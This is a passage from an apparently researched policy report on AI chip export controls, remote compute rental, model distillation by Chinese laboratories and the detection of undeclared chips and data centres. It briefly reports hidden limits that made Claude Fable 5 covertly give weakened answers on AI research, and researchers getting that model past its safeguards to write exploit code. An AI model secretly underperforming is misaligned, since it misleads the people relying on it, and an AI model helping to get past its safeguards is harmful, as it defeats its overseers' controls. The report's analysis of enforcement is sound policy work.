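The rule can apply even if a chip never moves, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, which needs its own licence. An operator that lawfully imported its chips in 2024 would need a licence to start renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer in 2027. The operator is liable even if it had no part in the original sale. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

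Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence, and an application alone isn't enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say this part of the rule refers to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining it, though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP.

The same rule requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, whoever uses them. BIS decides each application individually and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter files monthly reports that name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, quantity and TPP (National Law Review (2026)). The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs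 one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

#### Recommender systems

The rule makes an exception for computing power that runs only a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The system must not generate new content, and the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. Katten warn that the rule's introduction contradicts this exception by stating that operators serving recommender systems can carry on for 90 days and then need a licence.

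This exception will be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and a provider that doesn't look at the customer's programs can judge only by the pattern of use. A steady overnight load would be suspicious on chips whose use should rise and fall with viewing, but companies also retrain recommender systems, perhaps at night when demand is low.

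### When a data centre will not name its customers

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The regulations give no figure for "high", so a supplier that thinks a data centre will probably serve a restricted company can't be sure whether it "knows" this. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier must collect information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. But if the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

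A refusal was weak evidence when the rule came out, because honest operators also had good reason to refuse. Most Malaysian operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times. The presumption gives them a reason to rewrite those agreements. Once most of them have done so, fewer honest operators will refuse, and suppliers will be able to infer more from a refusal.

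A dishonest operator can send the supplier a false customer list, which is easier than refusing to provide one. The supplier can compare the list with company registers and ask for contracts, but it can't see who logs in. The false list will matter mainly later, if investigators obtain the operator's records and discover the lie.

### What a provider can infer from usage and billing

Without reading a customer's data, a cloud provider knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long, whether the chips worked as one group, how much data went in and out, where the customer's staff logged in from, and which account paid.

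Hours of use give a firm upper limit on what the customer could have trained. Suppose it rents 700 H100s for 90 days:

700 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 1.5 million chip-hours

That is only about half of what DeepSeek reported for V3, so the customer can't have completed a training run of that size there, even if it used every chip around the clock. The customer could have done the rest with another provider.

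Usage can also show that a company is not the reseller it claims to be. A real reseller has many customers, whose jobs start and stop at different times. If a supposed reseller's 700 chips run a single job for two months, it probably has only one customer, and the provider can ask who that customer is.

Finding out where that customer is can be harder. Log-ins from Hangzhou would be good evidence, but a renter can route its connection through a computer in Singapore. Working hours don't help, because Hangzhou, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur share the same time. Holidays might help, since engineers in mainland China usually have the first days of October off and those in Singapore do not. A drop in log-ins that week would be a weak clue, but the provider already has the records needed to check for it.

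Billing records show very little about what rented computing power is used for. A climate model and a weapons simulation could run on the same number of chips for the same number of weeks and cost the same.

All of this assumes that the provider runs the chips. In colocation, the operator supplies space, electricity and cooling for servers that belong to its customers. It knows who holds the lease and how much electricity they use, but Tan notes that it may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import, which would help to find large clusters but would not identify their users.

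### Renting in small pieces or through intermediaries

A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies. It would have 3,500 chips, or about 55 million TPP, and no data centre would exceed the threshold. As law firms describe the rule, providers do not have to report ordinary rentals below the threshold, so nobody would add up the five rentals.

Splitting the rental this way makes it harder to train one large model, because five distant sites would be slow to exchange the data needed. If the developer did connect the sites, they might count as linked. But the developer could easily use separate sites to answer users' questions or run small experiments, which make up much of an AI company's work.

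Intermediaries are a more serious weakness. The rule applies if a permitted customer trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or merely provides the restricted company with a model, but the data centre has to find out whether this is happening. For example, the Johor operator's Singaporean customer might rent computing power to a reseller in Dubai that serves Hangzhou. When the operator asks, the Singaporean company truthfully names the reseller. The reseller says it has "various enterprise clients", so the operator still doesn't know who is using its chips.

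The law firm Katten advises data centres to prohibit resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit customers, and track how much computing power each corporate group uses across linked sites. These measures would catch a careless intermediary, but an auditor would need to trace payments as far as Hangzhou to catch a dishonest one.

The renter can also disguise its identity, for example by setting up a company in Singapore with its own management and transferring the AI work there. BIS anticipated this, and wants ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A founder who controls the new company through friends' shareholdings is much harder to find than a parent that owns 100% of it, especially for a data centre that cannot demand bank records.

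### Objections to the rule

#### Cost

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Operators now have to investigate customers, amend contracts and perhaps wait for a licence from Washington. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect a limited effect on builders, because many of their clients are American cloud companies. Operators that serve Chinese customers will be affected most. Some honest Chinese customers will inevitably lose access too, because the rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered rather than how they behave.

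#### Privacy

CDT argued that some of the disclosures required by the 2024 proposal would break the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law that generally requires a subpoena or other legal process for such disclosures. It also objected to how much customer data would be kept and for how long. According to law firms, the 2026 rule requires less, mainly evidence that the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. That still exposes commercial secrets, since any competitor would like to know who the customers are and how many chips each one rents. Tan suggests letting operators report to the authorities confidentially. This would protect them from rivals, but some would be just as unhappy about sharing their customer list with a foreign government.

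#### Sovereignty

A Malaysian company that rents out computers in Malaysia may now need permission from the US government. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of interfering in its trade with other countries and of "overstretching the concept of national security" (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Malaysia's trade minister was less critical, saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip" (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

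His answer is reasonable for future purchases, since a seller can attach conditions to its goods. It is less convincing for chips bought before November 2026, when nobody had told operators they would need a licence to choose their customers.

#### Whether rental was already forbidden

BIS says the operator should have known about the licence requirement. It reads the 2023 wording "for an entity" as already requiring a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the rule had been there all along without anyone seeing it.

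The bureau's claim is narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't cover a Chinese customer that used 30% of a site, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule without it.

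Nvidia's own conditions were stricter in one respect. It required its cloud partners to limit all Chinese business to 49% of their services, The Straits Times reports. An operator that stayed at 48% may have been obeying Nvidia or avoiding a legal risk. It would be unfair to treat such a figure as a sign of concealment, or rentals from 2024 as proof that an operator meant to break the law.

#### Data centres in the United States

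A Chinese developer that can't rent 1,000 chips in Johor can try to rent them in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, but chips in an American data centre have not left the country. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American providers check their foreign customers.

One reply is that American providers are much easier to investigate. A US court can order them to hand over records, and officials don't need a foreign government's help to visit the data centre. But investigators first need a reason to look at a particular customer, and a licence application would have given them one.

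## Buying access to AI models

A Chinese developer that can't rent 1,000 chips in Johor may still be able to open an account with an American company and use a model trained on 100,000. The company can close the account within minutes, whereas a server that has reached Shanghai will work until it breaks. But the developer keeps every answer it has received, and closing the account doesn't affect any model it has already trained on those answers.

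### What the provider can see

A provider that sells access directly has better evidence of its customer's purpose than any chip seller or data-centre operator does. Besides account and payment details, it has the customer's network addresses and the number, timing and text of the requests. Customers with confidential work often want the provider to delete that text quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest publicly available model, in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the change hurt its relations with customers, but it needed the data to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

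The provider learns less when another company makes the sale. A reseller looks to the provider like one large customer with mixed interests, because the provider receives the questions but only the reseller knows who asked them. When a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's sells the model, the cloud company usually holds the billing records, and its agreement with the developer determines how much the developer can see. In a private installation, the model runs on machines the customer controls, and the developer may receive nothing after delivery except payment.

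### Four explanations for very heavy use

Suppose a customer that nobody at the provider has heard of starts sending a million requests a week. It may be running a large business application, doing research, distilling the model (training another one on its answers), or working for a state or its armed forces. The provider would expect somewhat different records in each case:

| Explanation | Timing | Questions | What the customer could show |
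|---|---|---|---|
| Business application | Follows its users' waking hours | Fixed instructions followed by varied questions from real people | A working product with customers |
| Research or evaluation | Bursts followed by silence | The same test questions, repeated for each new model | A research team and published results |
| Distillation | Steady, with a quick switch to each new model | Thousands of variations on a few valuable skills | Little that explains the volume |
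| State or military work | Office hours or round the clock | Translation, coding, reports, planning | A government contract, if the state buys openly |

These records often look alike. A shop's chatbot sends the same instructions with every question, so its requests can look as repetitive as those of a customer distilling the model. A bank's requests don't follow anyone's waking hours if it summarises documents overnight. State work is the hardest to recognise, because an army's translators and a news agency's may paste in much the same text. Unless a document names a military unit, the provider has to rely on knowing who the customer is.

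Coordination between accounts is more informative than anything in a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any consultancy might write that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as legitimate use, although a university class doing the same exercise would look similar for a few hours.

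Training on a model's answers can also be legitimate. Developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that text generated by stronger models is probably researchers' most useful resource for day-to-day improvements. Providers' terms have long prohibited using such text to build a competitor, but Lambert knows of no action against smaller developers who did so.

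Restrictions on suspicious use can easily affect honest researchers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its usefulness for AI research, then withdrew them within about a day after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A researcher who gets an open refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may publish a wrong result.

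### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence".

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills it sought | Anthropic's published grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
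| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

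The laboratories allegedly reached Claude through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of false accounts. On average, each account did very little:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 = 667 exchanges

A keen programmer could send that many in a few weeks. Distillers are a tiny share of all customers, so testing accounts one at a time would mostly flag honest people. Anthropic therefore had to find what the distillers' accounts had in common.

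Some of Anthropic's grounds for the attribution are much stronger than others. A shared payment method shows that the same people control several accounts, but not who those people are. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, but plenty of honest customers also switch on the first day. The metadata that led to named employees is the best evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish it, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution.

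#### What others confirmed

Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't name the companies or the cases. The clearest separate support comes from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI has its own records, so this is a second source, but both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek.

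In April, the White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named the same three laboratories and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, including Fable 5.

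The advisory is independent confirmation only to the extent that the agencies had their own evidence. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have repeated some of Anthropic's findings in the advisory. They may also have intercepted communications that no company has seen. The public summaries don't show how much of the advisory came from each source.

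#### What the companies and Beijing answered

None of the three laboratories immediately answered a request for comment in February, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Rallies Industry to Combat AI Model Theft*. After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* found no public reply from the ministry or the companies to the specific allegations. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers might advise a company facing possible sanctions to say nothing.

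China's commerce ministry had given a fuller answer over the summer, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after the American ones to be the result of copying.

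The argument about timing is partly convincing in Moonshot's case. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on public sale for about 18 days, three in June before a US order took it offline and the rest in July. That is too little time to build a new model around another company's answers, but it could be enough to add some late in training, especially for a laboratory already collecting answers from 17 other models.

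#### How much the distillation helped

The American agencies claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Lambert thinks this kind of claim goes too far. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and thinks they were probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. For the other two companies, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which comes to 150–400 billion tokens in all. That is a substantial amount, since one of the main training sets for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion.

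He still doubts that distillation was crucial. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being scored. The model has to generate those attempts itself, on its developer's chips. But his estimate covers only one provider and only the traffic Anthropic caught. The distillation probably helped, but nobody outside the laboratories has shown by how much.

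Some Chinese models say they are Claude when users ask what they are, a clue that anyone can check without access to logs. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. But the public web also contains a lot of text written by Claude, so a model may have learned to say this from there.

The sums involved are small, so an analyst who watched only for large payments would miss the whole campaign. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 150–400 billion tokens would cost $1.5–4 million, about as much as five to twelve eight-chip Blackwell servers at the American price estimated earlier.

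### Identity checks and tiered access

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to know where a customer is and who owns it, and it can make the same mistakes about a parent company that a chip seller can. After the February campaigns, it tightened identity checks on university, security research and start-up accounts, where it had found the most abuse.

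Identity checks make it hard to open large numbers of false accounts, because 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 plausible customers. As with rented compute, they do little about a reseller that passes the check and then sells access to anyone. Rules based on country would also miss distillers in other countries. According to PYMNTS, Google says the extraction attempts it disrupted in 2025 came from researchers and private companies around the world.

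Providers also have a reason not to scrutinize their heaviest users too closely, because these are often their best customers. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments are turning private companies into gatekeepers whose commercial interests don't always match the public's. The interests may match in the case of distillation, since a customer who distills a provider's model is likely to become a competitor, but a paying military customer doesn't pose that threat.

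Anthropic uses tiers of access for the most dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme.

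The tiers affect how much a suspicious request reveals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Programmers fixing their own software will trigger them constantly, so one blocked request is very weak evidence of intent. On Mythos 5, the provider knows the organisation and the work it applied to do. If a bank that applied to test its own systems starts probing a power company's, the provider can ask the bank why. Vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee at an honest bank, but it lets the provider compare requests with the work described in the application.

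### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 showed that a provider may be unable to withdraw access selectively. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. By its own account, it received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off every user. Seven hours after the order arrived, Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

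That is very fast for export control. The Commerce Department took about 17 months to get from visiting Megaspeed to blacklisting it. The shutdown was also crude, because the order depended on users' citizenship, which Anthropic had never needed to know. An IP address shows roughly where someone is connecting from, and a company register shows who owns an employer, but neither shows the citizenship of an engineer in California. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider now whether they need such controls.

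#### Why the government acted

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow. It tested weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and said they could all produce the same demonstration.

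S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also said the Commerce Department didn't need to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, as it does for licences, because it had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders have only Anthropic's tests to judge by, and Anthropic had a lot of revenue at stake.

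It was also unclear whether the government had the power to do this. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on the provider's servers. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but Reddie considers it an open question whether using a model to answer that person's questions counts as one.

#### How access came back

In a letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees without a licence. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and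 Mythos 5* (2026). The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide but limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, and quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. It did not announce a system for checking users' nationality, so if Commerce sent the same order again, Anthropic might well have to cut off all users again.

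Anyone who had used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June still had its answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a permanent cut-off would set distillers back only temporarily, and that it would hurt the independent laboratories most because the large Chinese technology companies have plenty of their own data.

### When the customer is an army

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It announced the contracts publicly, so observers knew the armed forces were buying access to AI models without having to infer it from payments or prompts. It was harder to establish how the armed forces would use the models.

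Anthropic and the department later disagreed over how the models could be used. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. The main case was still going in July.

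If the department had accepted the bans, Anthropic would have struggled to tell whether the department was following them on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet. A supplier knows which version of the model it delivered and how many users the contract covers. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and test those refusals before delivery, but it normally sees no prompts afterward. Any of its employees who have security clearances and work on the network may see a good deal, but the law may forbid them to tell their own managers.

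Even reading the prompts wouldn't always show the supplier whether a use is allowed. An analyst might give the model 5,000 messages and ask who plans to attend a meeting. This is ordinary military intelligence if the messages come from foreign soldiers, but it may be the surveillance that the contract prohibits if they come from American protesters. The request is worded the same way in both cases, and the model can't reliably identify whose messages they are. The supplier would have to depend on the department's own inspectors, courts and whistleblowers.

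The supplier might also be unable to withdraw access if the weights are on customer machines it can't reach. When the contract ended, it would have to ask the customer to delete its copy and trust that the customer had done so.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A user then needs no account or payment, and no provider receives their questions. The website that hosts the files may log the download, but the downloader can share any number of copies. Reddie notes that published models have so far escaped US export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after release.

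Even a complete list of downloads would be of little use, because a military laboratory that downloaded an open model would be one name among thousands of ordinary users. Nearly 200 American start-ups, for example, asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to China's commerce ministry. The laboratory could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards without any provider noticing.

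Published weights also limit what providers achieve by catching distillers. If a laboratory trains a model on answers from another company's model and publishes the weights, people who never had an account with either company can use what the new model learned.

People who download an open model still need chips to run it. A few eight-chip servers are enough for a small team to use even a very large one, and a purchase of that size rarely attracts attention.

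## Counting all chips and finding undeclared data centres

Checks on orders, servers and accounts start from a known buyer. Officials have no known buyer to start from when compute is undeclared, meaning that the holder of the chips or data centres has not reported them to the body that monitors them. They can instead count the chips that leave the factories and work out how many are unaccounted for, or they can look for the data centres themselves.

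### How many chips there are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates deliveries by the five largest chip designers from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. A companion database divides the chips among owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used these figures to work out how much could be hidden:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 |
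| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |

The figures of 1.12 million and 20.2 million "chips" are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were sold up to the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's computing power to Chinese companies, which fits 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The unit matters when searching for physical chips because a newer B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be only 44,000 chips.

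The total is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Most of the 3.36 million in the last row probably belongs to ordinary companies. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects, firms that buy their own machines, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud providers, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it alone would account for a quarter of the row.

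Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This figure is a judgement, and it assumes that the other 19 million chips are with the owners in the database. But Epoch AI's figures record who bought the chips, and a smuggled chip normally has a respectable first buyer, so it can be listed under that buyer's name while it runs in another country.

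### What a gap in the count means

The accounting itself is simple:

chips made − chips found − chips scrapped = chips missing

Unfortunately, a small error in a large total can hide a lot. If the count is wrong by 2%:

20.2 million × 0.02 = 404,000

That is enough for four clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

Public estimates are much less accurate than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" row, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A month earlier it had cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Both mistakes occurred in careful work, and each was larger than any covert programme is likely to be.

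A count of running chips will also fall short of sales, because chips spend weeks or months with server makers, on ships and in half-built data centres. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming chips take three months to come into use. An inspector who counted only running chips would have missed the other 4 million or so.

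Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with what they call material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A shortfall of 20 kg might be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft.

A shortfall of chips is similarly weak evidence. Say that errors in the count follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400,000, and that officials come up 400,000 short. If nobody has hidden anything, the error is one standard deviation. If someone has hidden 100,000 chips, the error has to explain only the other 300,000, or 0.75 of a standard deviation. The likelihood ratio is:

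e^(−0.75²/2) ÷ e^(−1²/2) = 0.755 ÷ 0.607 = 1.24

An official who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden cluster that size should now raise that to 12%. To catch 95% of such clusters with a false alarm rate of 5%, the official would need a count with a standard deviation of about 30,000 chips, or 0.15% of the total.

A government could get much closer to that than Epoch AI can, because chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution. They are separate objects with serial numbers, and their makers know exactly how many they produced. Errors in an official register would come from false entries, unreported scrapping, and chips sold before the register began. Waiting a few months would also help distinguish stolen chips from those held up in a warehouse, which turn up later.

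#### Two real gaps

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) relies on press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered servers equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips is over a third of the imports. But the catalogue may have left out chips in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

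Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* identifies the other gap by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. At $326,000 to $489,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 52,000 and 79,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the records don't prove it. Customs services often classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from, and some of the servers may have had no AI chips.

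#### Estimating what nobody recorded

Epoch AI has also tried two ways of estimating how many Nvidia chips smugglers took to China up to the end of 2025, including those that left no public trace.

One estimate starts with allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to 530,000 on the assumption that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the trade. The other estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each one handles, which gives 700,000. The combined central estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

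The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases, and perhaps the same chips, appear in both. The crucial assumption is the 25% detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, because nobody can measure how much smuggling goes undetected.

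### Looking for the buildings

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat and has to get rid of it, so someone searching for a hidden one can look for cooling equipment from above or for the power going in. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how both signs fade as the site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
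|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres of this size or larger; also smelters, paper mills and chip factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres; also large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Outdoor units like those for ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 data centres; also millions of businesses in the United States alone |

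The counts of data centres are worldwide estimates and probably too low, since they leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

The site with 10,000 H100-equivalents looks odd because it has cooling towers but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

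#### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts rests largely on one piece of software. Joshua Clymer's classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are very little evidence about small sites. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also has nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single open analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research.

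False alarms are a problem here, as they are in screening chip orders. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings and one hidden data centre, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the buildings. Analysts would have about 1,000 buildings to check. If they also had electricity records, and only 2% of the flagged buildings drew a steady 10 megawatts, about 20 would remain, few enough to visit. Electricity records can also reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above.

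This requires electricity companies to cooperate, which a hostile state can forbid. Even with their help, a steady load has many innocent causes. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, draw power as steadily as a cluster training a model, and US officials have identified 137 of them in the country, some as large as 500 megawatts.

Other methods help mainly after investigators already suspect a particular site. Aircraft can photograph a building at an angle and in more detail than satellites can, but the state can refuse to let them fly over its territory. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even from an underground site, if someone can place them close enough. Intercepting the site's internet traffic reveals little, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

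#### Sites that someone has tried to hide

All these limits apply to buildings whose owners did not try to hide them. An owner who did could generate power on site to bypass the grid, or put the chips inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out with full confidence. They say they did not investigate concealment in much depth.

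A site's absence from public maps does not suggest that anyone is hiding it. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Researchers had expanded the survey, and they may not yet have reached many of the sites still missing from it.

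### Legal limits far below what satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about 13 times the US remote-access threshold of about 758 H100s. A site just over that threshold has cooling equipment like a hotel's, so the US government can't use satellites to confirm that nobody has broken the rule.

Some proposals for international agreements would set the limit much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would also ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of its estimate for DeepSeek's R1 model.

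One can estimate how long a hidden cluster would take to break that ban:

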